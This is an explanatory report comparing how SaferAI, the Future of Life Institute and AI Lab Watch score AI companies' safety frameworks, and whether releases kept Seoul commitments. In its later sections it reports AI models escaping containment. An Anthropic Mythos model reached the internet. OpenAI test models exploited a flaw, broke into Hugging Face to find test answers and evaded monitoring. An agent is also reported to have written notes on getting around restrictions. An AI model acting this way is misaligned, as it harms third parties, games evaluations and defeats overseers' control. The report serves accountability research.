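Stein-Perlman started the site alone and without funding, according to *Introducing AI Lab Watch*. When he announced a rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" but thought they were much better than nothing, and that he saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. That is a fair question, and it also applies to letter grades.

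### How weighting affects a grade

The Index's overall grade is a poor guide to whether a company kept its Seoul promise. Frameworks are one of the six areas, so they count for a sixth of the score. A separate indicator covers adherence to the Commitments, but it is one of ten in a different area, information sharing.

Mistral, which had no framework, shows how little publishing one can change a company's overall grade. If it published a framework that earned a B-, worth 2.7 points, it would match Anthropic's grade and have one of the best frameworks in the industry. Its overall score would rise by at most 0.45 (2.7 ÷ 6), from 0.33 to 0.78. That is a D-, so most readers would still see a very bad grade.

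Z.ai has a higher overall grade than xAI, although xAI published a framework and Z.ai did not. One reason is that xAI failed on current harms, where the experts criticised it over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of people, including minors. This is a serious failing that belongs in an index of safety conduct, but it is not evidence about whether xAI kept its Seoul promise.

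The experts' weighting of criteria within each area is unknown. One expert might care most about thresholds and another about who can stop a release, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A C could mean that every expert thought a framework mediocre, or it could be the average of one expert's B+ and another's D-.

Letter grades can also make small differences look large. The institute's text gives OpenAI an overall C+, but its table shows a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition. The table appears to round down, since OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3, so the apparent fall depends on 0.02 points. xAI scored 0.65 and would have passed with 0.7.

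### No framework and a poor framework

A company that has published no framework has broken the promise in the opening statement of the Commitments. One that has published a weak framework has kept that promise but may have fallen short of paragraphs II to IV, and outsiders can at least criticise what it published.

The Index's grades for frameworks blur this distinction. Four of the nine companies have no framework. Of these, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. The experts gave some credit for having dedicated safety teams and for signing safety commitments, though one expert dismissed the commitments as "generic". xAI, which has a framework, got a D, one step above Z.ai. A reader who saw only the letters would probably assume that Z.ai had published a slightly worse framework than xAI.

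The experts placed xAI so low because they judged its thresholds "effectively non-binding", since the framework lacks a clear decision-maker and any body to oversee decisions. A framework that never affects a release may protect the public no better than having none, but a grader can make that point without putting both companies on the same scale. The simplest solution would be to mark a missing framework as "none" and keep the letter grades for frameworks that exist. The rubric by Alaga and colleagues comes close to this, because its F describes a framework that fails almost completely.

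The Index has also depended on what companies say about themselves. In November 2025, the institute's comparison table described xAI's framework as published and "substantially implemented", the same status as Anthropic's, based on xAI's own survey response. That table also listed Z.ai as having a published framework, but the 2026 edition no longer does. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

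### Graders who campaign

The two organisations that give letter grades also campaign. The Midas Project publicly presses companies to change course and tries to mobilise their employees and customers. The Future of Life Institute wants the Index to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the first edition was not meant to shame anybody. By July 2026, he was saying that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

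Some of the Index's indicators reflect this agenda. One records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could keep all the Seoul commitments and still score badly on both indicators.

This is a reason for caution, but the grades are still worth considering. Tegmark does not set them, and the institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, but most are academics. The factual findings also mostly agree with METR's register, which does not grade companies. The judgements of quality are harder to check. The institute could help by publishing each expert's grades anonymously, so that readers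 could see how far the experts agreed.

### Replies from the companies

Companies can answer the Index's survey before the grades come out. Five of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition did so, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) presented this as a win for transparency. Five of the nine companies in the 2026 edition answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition.

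The Midas Project has drawn more specific replies by making specific allegations. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the group asked Google whether it had published new risk tests for a February 2026 update to Gemini's "Deep Think" mode. A spokesperson replied that the tests of an earlier model still applied, and later said Google had also run further safety evaluations. When the group accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards its framework required, OpenAI argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Outsiders can check both replies against the companies' own texts, which they cannot do with a letter grade such as a C+.

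## What a 65-criterion scoring of twelve frameworks found

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, has done the most detailed scoring of the companies' frameworks, grading all twelve published ones on 65 criteria. The totals range from 34% of the available marks for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasons for the scores.

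SaferAI first rated six companies in October 2024, using everything they had published. Anthropic scored highest and xAI lowest, with 0 out of 5, according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. SaferAI then switched to the 65 criteria and released the first results based on them in July 2025, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. The study of all twelve frameworks followed in December 2025, and SaferAI revised it in 2026. The figures below come from the revised version and differ slightly from those in the original, which gave Anthropic 35% and a median of 18.5%.

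### How the scoring works

The criteria are adapted to AI from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall under four equally weighted dimensions. The scoring covered the frameworks available in October 2025.

| Dimension | What it covers | Criteria | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, unknown risks, and how each could lead to harm | 9 | 25% |
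| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, thresholds, and halting | 15 | 25% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards, and checks on whether they work | 21 | 25% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can challenge them, audits, and openness | 20 | 25% |

Each criterion gets one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% only if its practice is exemplary.

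Discretionary language lowers a framework's score. OpenAI and G42, for example, both describe outside checks on their safeguards against misuse but leave those checks optional, so each got 25% on that criterion.

The criteria within a dimension have different weights. Halting counts for 20% of a group of criteria that makes up 65% of its dimension, and the dimension counts for 25% of the total, so halting determines only 3.25% of a company's score (0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25). The totals are therefore a poor guide to whether a company has promised to stop, and readers interested in paragraph IV will learn more from the score for that criterion.

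### The totals

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
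| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| *Median* | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| *Peer ceiling* | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

A company's total is the average of its four dimension scores. Anthropic's is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34.25, which rounds to 34%.

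Anthropic leads only because of its governance score. On the other three dimensions alone, OpenAI would come first with 32.7%, Anthropic would come second with 29.3%, and G42 would fall from third to fifth. Governance is also the dimension where a company can most easily gain marks by describing its committees and reporting lines in more detail.

### The peer ceiling

The "peer ceiling" in the last row is the 54% a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion. That is three times the median. Combining the top company score in each dimension would give only 37.5%, so good practices are spread across many companies, and no company comes close to having them all.

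On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than the leading developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Amazon describes its security measures most precisely, down to the encryption standards. Microsoft makes named senior executives responsible for risks, Nvidia promises regular safety drills, and Cohere explains most clearly how it prioritizes risks.

The ceiling is useful for answering the complaint that SaferAI demands the impossible, because at least one company has already put each of these practices in writing. Anthropic scores about 63% of the ceiling, and the median company scores a third.

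A less flattering explanation, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42 can easily promise a strict response to a dangerous model if it does not expect to build one soon.

The gap between the median and the ceiling is largest in governance, at 55 percentage points, and smallest in risk analysis, at 22. The paper suggests that the causes differ. In governance, AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had. In risk analysis, there may not yet be a good method for estimating the risk from a frontier model.

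### Acceptable risk and numerical thresholds

All twelve companies scored 0% on stating a risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. The Commitments do not require companies to state it this way. Meta scored highest on risk tolerance overall, with 22%, mainly because it lists the outcomes it wants to prevent. Its 10% on one of the numerical criteria seems generous, since Meta got it for hoping that its framework would encourage research on measuring risk.

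Numbers are also rare in the thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Magic share the highest score, 25%. One of OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds does include a number, requiring AI to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and to keep this up for several months.

Companies are even less specific about how well their safeguards must work. A framework could require, for instance, that fewer than 1% of attempted jailbreaks succeed, but no company scored above 10% for setting such a limit. Security is a partial exception, since Google DeepMind scored 50% for tying its thresholds to RAND's security levels.

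The lack of numbers for safeguards matters because Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments asks a company to judge whether residual risk would stay below its threshold. To check that judgement, an outsider needs to know how dangerous the model is and how much the safeguards reduce the danger. Google DeepMind had the highest score, 50%, for explaining why its thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk acceptable.

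### Halting

No company scored more than 50% on halting. For full marks, a company has to commit to pausing whenever it cannot show that its safeguards are good enough. It also has to explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable, and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI |
| 25% | G42, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic |
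| 10% | Google DeepMind, Naver |
| 0% | Cohere |

OpenAI lost marks for not covering the withdrawal of a model, Anthropic for weaker language on deployment, and Meta for the condition that a model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. These deductions are reasonable, but paragraph IV does not mention withdrawal, so a company could satisfy that paragraph without earning full marks here.

xAI's score is hard to defend. Its framework states that the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which the authors themselves describe as heavily hedged. Yet xAI has the same score as Meta, whose commitment to stop they call clear. It also has twice the score of Microsoft, which promises outright to pause development and deployment. The authors marked Microsoft down because they found its trigger for a pause vague, but xAI's is no more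 precise, and "may" leaves the company free to do nothing.

### Loss of control and unknown risks

The companies scored lowest on measures against loss of control. SaferAI looked for "assurance processes", or ways to show that a model will not cause harm even though it is capable of it. The median score was 6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, for describing how a safe model would behave, but did not turn this into measurable tests. Google DeepMind followed with 22% and Anthropic with 14%.

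xAI got 0%, although its honesty score is one of the few numerical thresholds that relate to loss of control. The two results are compatible, because a company can set a limit for dishonesty without explaining how it would make a model honest.

Part of the problem is that researchers do not yet know which measures would work. But companies could also earn marks for plans to develop such measures, with technical milestones and a date by which each would be necessary, and no company scored above 25% for its plans.

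Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and the other three scored 10% or less. A framework that covers only biological weapons and cyberattacks, for example, gives staff no reason to look for other risks.

### Independent oversight

Most frameworks leave the final decision to executives and do not describe anyone with the independence to challenge them. The exceptions are spread across different companies:

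- **Risk officer:** Only Anthropic has a clearly defined one, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The authors could not tell whether the officer makes decisions or checks other people's.
- **Committee of managers for risk:** G42 is the only company with a formal one.
- **Board committee:** OpenAI and Naver both scored 90%. No other company scored above 25%.
- **Internal audit:** Seven companies scored 0%. Microsoft had the highest score, 50%.
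- **Outside audit:** G42 promises annual audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic promised roughly annual reviews, but only of whether it followed its procedures, so a reviewer could approve the paperwork for a bad decision.

All twelve frameworks scored 0% on promising that outside evaluators could report their findings without company interference. An outside test is much less useful to the public if the company can edit or suppress the results.

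*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several systems for governing AI, also finds the companies' voluntary commitments weak in this respect. The commitments have the weakest institutional design of the systems it examines, although they apply to the most capable models. Companies do not have to justify their safety decisions to any outside body.

### Why trackers rank Google DeepMind and Meta differently

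SaferAI places Meta just above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch places Meta well below it. The next table compares the trackers' results for five companies.

| Tracker | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, frameworks available in October 2025 | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, frameworks only, July 2025 | C | C | D+ | D+ | D+ |
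| Future of Life Institute, frameworks only, December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D+ |
| Future of Life Institute, frameworks only, July 2026 | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| AI Lab Watch, all safety work, order in July 2025 | 1st | 3rd | 2nd | 4th | 5th |

Meta scores 21.25% in the SaferAI study, just ahead of Google DeepMind at 20.5%. The gap comes entirely from governance, where Meta has 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. Each company's scores on the other three dimensions add up to 70, so without governance they would tie at an average of 23.3%.

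On the halting criterion, Google DeepMind scored 10% and Meta scored 50%. If Google DeepMind had also scored 50%, that alone would have raised its total by 1.3 points (40 × 0.0325), enough to overtake Meta.

AI Lab Watch scores companies on much that SaferAI leaves out. Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 52% for safety research and Meta 25%, and also scored Google DeepMind higher on planning and on sharing information about risks. A company with a large research programme and a vague framework will do better on AI Lab Watch than in SaferAI's study without either result being wrong.

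SaferAI's earlier ratings support this explanation. In October 2024, when it still considered all of a company's publications, it rated Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta "very weak". The comparison is imperfect because Meta had not yet published a framework, so Meta gained both from writing one and from SaferAI's later decision to consider only frameworks.

According to Stelling and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute draws on SaferAI's ratings when it grades frameworks, so the grades in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) are not fully independent evidence. The institute's experts can still reach different conclusions from SaferAI. Between July and December 2025, they raised Google DeepMind's grade for frameworks from D+ to C+, while SaferAI lowered several of the company's scores because of the version of its framework published in September.

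Small differences in score can also move a company several places in the Future of Life Institute's overall ranking. In December 2025, the institute ranked xAI fourth with 1.17 points and Meta sixth with 1.10. By July 2026, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). xAI's score had fallen by about half, but Meta's had risen by only 0.22. For companies in the middle of any of these lists, the individual scores are more informative than the order.

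### How much weight the scores can bear

SaferAI scores what companies wrote, so a company that ignores its framework loses no marks. SaferAI acknowledges this, and cites xAI's release of Grok 4 without the safety report it had promised. It argues that a framework is a company's formal, continuing commitment, whereas a research paper or system card shows only what the company did once. Counting every publication would also favour large companies, which publish more.

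A company may also do more in private than it has put in writing. SaferAI's authors see little reason to keep such plans secret unless they are sensitive. They add that a safety team that can't get a promise into the framework may also lack influence over decisions. This is plausible, but a company's lawyers might remove a promise that its engineers keep anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside checks on compliance are still limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standard audits exist. Malcolm Murray, one of SaferAI's four authors, also helped write that report.

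The standard is deliberately demanding because it describes good risk management in a mature industry. According to the paper, AI is not one and may need methods nobody has invented. Anthropic's score of 34% should therefore not be read as a failing exam mark. Nor does it show that Anthropic kept a third of its Seoul promise, since many criteria, such as staff training and a strong "tone from the top", have no counterpart in the Commitments.

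Scoring also requires judgement. One researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two others reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. But people who share an employer and a view of risk management may agree more easily than outsiders would.

Some errors got through. The original version named Amazon as the leader in risk treatment, with 41%, while the revised version has Anthropic at 41% and Amazon at 23%. The revised version still praises Google DeepMind for naming three governance councils, although its own comparison of versions shows the company had removed their names. Such mistakes are easy to make across 780 scores, and publishing the reasons lets readers find them.

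G42 placed third, but SaferAI had a conflict of interest, which it discloses in the study, because it contributed to G42's framework. A framework written with SaferAI's help would likely match SaferAI's criteria fairly well. SaferAI does not appear to have been lenient on every criterion, since G42 scored 0% on having a board committee for risk and only 2% on measures against loss of control. Leaving G42 out would lower the peer ceiling only from 54% to about 52%, using the study's own weights.

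Anthropic's score is out of date because SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. If dropping the promise to pause reduced Anthropic's halting score to zero and nothing else changed, its total would fall by 1.6 points to 32.6%, just behind OpenAI's.

A full rescoring could raise or lower Anthropic's score. Its July 2026 policy has a section on outside review of its risk reports, which might earn marks under SaferAI's criteria. The paper mentions the February rewrite and credits Anthropic with explaining it at length, but does not score it. SaferAI is not known to have published newer ratings. Researchers at UC Berkeley assessed the risk management of several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, in April 2026, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

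### Other studies of how firmly the texts bind

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) judge OpenAI more harshly than SaferAI does. They borrow a method from research on how objects shape what people do. A speed bump and a locked gate both affect drivers, for example, but only the gate stops them. They similarly ask whether OpenAI's framework demands an action, meaning that people cannot work around the requirement, or only requests, encourages or allows it.

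They report three main findings:

1. The framework requests tests for a small minority of AI risks and demands none. The authors compare the three areas it puts first with a catalogue of 24 categories of risk.
2. It encourages OpenAI to deploy models with a "medium" ability to enable severe harm, because the 2025 version removed that level and requires no extra safeguards for it.
3. It allows the chief executive to reject the safety advisers' recommendations or decide without them.

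The third finding is the strongest because it is based on OpenAI's own wording. In the paper's scoring, the board's power to reverse a decision counts only as a request for oversight, since nothing guarantees that the board will act.

The other two depend heavily on the method. The paper describes the framework as "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which cannot physically stop a company from skipping a test. By that standard, no company's framework could demand anything, however strictly worded. The paper also treats the removal of the "medium" level as encouragement, when "allows" would describe it better. Many of the untested risks, such as discrimination, are not among the severe risks that the Commitments cover.

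SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for having a safety advisory group and 90% for board oversight, but only 50% for having people who can challenge management. Coggins and colleagues consider the same arrangements but ask whether anyone would have to obey them. A company can therefore score highly on governance even if its chief executive can overrule the advisers.

*Silent Revision* (2026) uses a more mechanical method. Its coders count a sentence as a commitment if the company or one of its officers is the subject and the sentence either contains a verb such as "will", "must", "aim" or "may" or describes a current practice. They then sort the commitments into categories, including one for what the company must do in response to a test result and another for safeguards that do not depend on any result. This distinction fits paragraph IV well, because a list of safeguards is a halt clause only if a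 particular finding triggers it. Because the coders count "may" as well as "must", they can also track promises that a company has softened but not deleted.

Some people at the companies reject the idea that a framework should bind the company that wrote it. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding.

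Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that flexibility makes sense if a framework is meant to help a company learn. But discretionary language makes it hard for outsiders to hold the company to account. The Commitments favour accountability, since they call for testable thresholds and public reporting on how companies carry out their promises. SaferAI is therefore right to take marks off for "may" and "as appropriate", even though the Seoul text itself uses "as appropriate".

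## Whether companies did what their frameworks say

The clearest failures are late or missing safety reports, because anyone can check whether and when a report was published. xAI, Google and OpenAI each released a model before publishing a report on its safety tests. Accusations that a company skipped a required safeguard are more serious but much harder to prove, and no authority is known to have ruled on one. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have applied stronger safeguards before they were certain that a model needed them, and OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026. No signatory is known to have abandoned a model because it could not make the model safe enough.

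### How an outsider can check

Checking a release against a framework takes four steps:

1. Find the version of the framework that applied on the day of the release. METR's register of old versions helps with this.
2. Establish when people outside the company could first use the model, even if the company called the release a preview or an experiment.
3. Find the system card, note its date, and compare the test results with the framework's thresholds.
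4. Compare the safeguards described in the card with those the framework requires for a model at that level.

If a company publishes no card, it has not reported its tests, but it may still have run them. Even a complete card is limited evidence, because the company wrote it and outsiders can rarely repeat the tests.

This method mostly cannot assess models that a company uses only internally, because they have no release date and usually no card. The public may not hear of them even when something goes wrong. California's law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but not to the public. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that a model escaped its containment. In Anthropic's case, a researcher had asked an early version of its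 Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then gained access to the wider internet. Other developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

### The study of the White House pledges

The most systematic check of this kind covers an older set of promises, the eight that the White House first announced in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of those promises. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

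Companies averaged only 17% on the promise to protect model weights, which had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Together, the sixteen companies earned about 8 of 48 possible points, and eleven earned none. Some of those eleven may have protected their weights but had good reasons not to describe their defences. Wang and colleagues also point out that some of the companies mostly do not develop models.

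The study does not measure whether companies kept their Seoul commitments. It covers only nine of the first sixteen signatories, leaving out xAI, Mistral and Zhipu among others, and it includes Apple and Adobe, which never joined. None of its indicators covers thresholds for intolerable risk or a promise to halt, and its evidence ends six weeks before the Paris deadline.

The same method would suit the Seoul Commitments better in one respect, because their paragraph VII covers public reporting on all the earlier paragraphs, which makes a company's silence harder to justify. Only one of the eight White House promises committed companies to report publicly, so silence about the other seven was not itself a breach.

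### Late and missing safety reports

xAI missed its own deadline of 10 May 2025 for finishing its draft framework, as the Midas Project noticed and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not even cover the Grok models that people were already using. xAI revised the text later that year, but the missed deadline weakens the case for counting the draft as a framework delivered on time.

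xAI then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had still not published any safety report for it. xAI's model card for Grok 4 has the date 20 August, so either TIME overlooked it or xAI posted it later than the date suggests. In both cases, the model was available for about six weeks before xAI reported on its safety.

| Model | Released | Safety report | Delay |
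|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2025 | Published after release | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Short card in mid-April; detailed test results on 28 April | 22 days for the card, 34 for the details |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None; OpenAI said it was not a frontier model | Not applicable |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Card dated 20 August | About six weeks |

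Google's delay drew the most formal complaint. On 29 August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. They objected to the late report, its lack of detail about outside testing, and Google's refusal to confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part. They asked Google to publish future reports on a fixed timetable, name its outside testers, and treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.

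Google had already explained the delay in April, when a senior director told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card when the model was ready for full launch. But days earlier, Google had deployed the model in any ordinary sense of the word by making it available to all its free users, of whom there are hundreds of millions according to TIME.

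Google told the parliamentarians that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by the AI Security Institute. Google also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model. However, it said it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it, so the institute's findings could not have affected the decision to release.

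The Commitments do not settle the complaint in the parliamentarians' favour. Paragraph VII sets no deadline for reports, and paragraph VIII does not require a company to involve a government tester before release. Paragraph I does require a company to assess a model before deploying it, but Google said it had done so, and there is no public evidence to the contrary. The complaint is stronger as a criticism of how Google interpreted its duty to report. People had been using the model for a month before they could read, in the document of 28 April, that it had made "significant" though not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking and had passed Google's early warning threshold for cyber risk.

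Google had earlier made a more specific promise to the White House, which was to produce reports for all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art. Fortune (2025) judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified.

OpenAI avoided the question of timing for GPT-4.1 by arguing that it was not a frontier model, since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many tests. The Commitments' definition partly supports this argument. It also means that a company can release a widely used model without a report as long as it has a stronger model.

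### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High ability in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment (behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

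In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it needed these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company's tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the model's system card had clarified it.

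OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on approximate ones. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's framework offers some support for each reading. In its table of thresholds, the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the column on risks. The column on safeguards requires misalignment safeguards without that condition. But in a separate table on long-range autonomy, OpenAI says it may require a report on misalignment safeguards for models that reach High in any area. This suggests that OpenAI did connect those safeguards with long-range autonomy.

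The Midas Project has the better argument about the wording, and OpenAI could have fixed the problem by revising the framework before the release. Because the requirement concerns large-scale internal use, proving a breach would still require evidence that outsiders do not have about how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model and with what protections.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan it could not comment on whether it was investigating. No official ruling on the allegation is known as of December 2026.

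The Midas Project made a simpler accusation that September. OpenAI had promised, in a governance document published in May 2026 to meet California's law, to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four areas, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that its main framework remained the foundation of its approach.

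That reply does not explain where the tiers are. OpenAI might have assigned them without publishing them, which could satisfy a promise to assess, but outsiders could not confirm that it had done so. The gap matters most for loss of control, because OpenAI's main framework has no threshold for that risk.

### The models that hacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and placed the models in an environment that was meant to be isolated. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the environment to the outside, and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

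Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was secure, and asked it to stop such tests until it could show that it could run them safely (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026). They also listed earlier warning signs, including notes in which an agent had explained how to get around OpenAI's internal restrictions.

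One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. The other was a more capable, unreleased model that OpenAI has not named. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several people who thought the unnamed model had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI's framework requires a halt to development. OpenAI did not directly answer whether it had. OpenAI later said that a different model, Astra, was the first it had designated Critical, so it evidently never gave the unnamed model that rating.

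The incident does not prove the rating was wrong. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to flaws "of all severity levels". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading covered the unnamed model but accepted that this phrase left room for dispute. The definition also covers new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, which is closer to what happened, although Hugging Face might not count as well protected.

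Outsiders cannot settle this, because an unreleased model has no system card. OpenAI has since deactivated the model, according to Fortune (2026).

The incident also reopened the dispute over misalignment safeguards. Models that had worked on their own for days clearly had more autonomy than OpenAI had found in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training and testing run in which models could use tools. This looks like a gap in the required safeguards. OpenAI's best defence is that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", but outsiders cannot easily judge whether that term applies to work they never see.

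California's attorney general opened a formal investigation into the incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Neither step is a finding that OpenAI broke a rule.

### Stronger safeguards and restricted releases

Companies have also followed their frameworks when doing so was costly or the evidence was unclear. The table shows the main cases where a company restricted, delayed or withdrew a model, or released it with stronger safeguards.

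| Model | What the company did | Whether its framework called for this |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Released it with level 3 safeguards | Yes, because Anthropic could not rule out the biological threshold |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, July 2025) | Treated it as High for biology | Yes, if the model was High, which OpenAI had not confirmed |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | Treated it as High for cybersecurity and limited access to advanced abilities | Yes, on the same condition |
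| First Mythos model (Anthropic, April 2026) | Limited it to selected organisations | Probably not |
| Unnamed model (OpenAI, summer 2026) | Deactivated it after the Hugging Face attack | Unknown, as OpenAI published no rating |
| Astra (OpenAI, August and September 2026) | Paused some training, delayed release and limited access to its cyber abilities | Yes, because it reached Critical |

The two decisions from 2025 are good evidence that frameworks can affect conduct, because both companies could have used the uncertainty as a reason to do less. OpenAI kept to this approach in later releases. It states in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it was treating the model as High for biology, like its other recent models.

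The release of GPT-5.3-Codex is evidence both for and against OpenAI having followed its framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but still added monitoring and restricted the most advanced abilities to trusted users. These safeguards were mainly against misuse by customers. The Midas Project's complaint was about safeguards against the model itself, so it could be valid even though OpenAI took precautions against misuse.

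Anthropic's limited release of Mythos is the best-known case of a company holding back a model. Anthropic gave the model to organisations that would use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company appears to have acted on its own judgement. The case shows that a developer can hold back a valuable product, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic would keep a promise in its policy when it would prefer not to.

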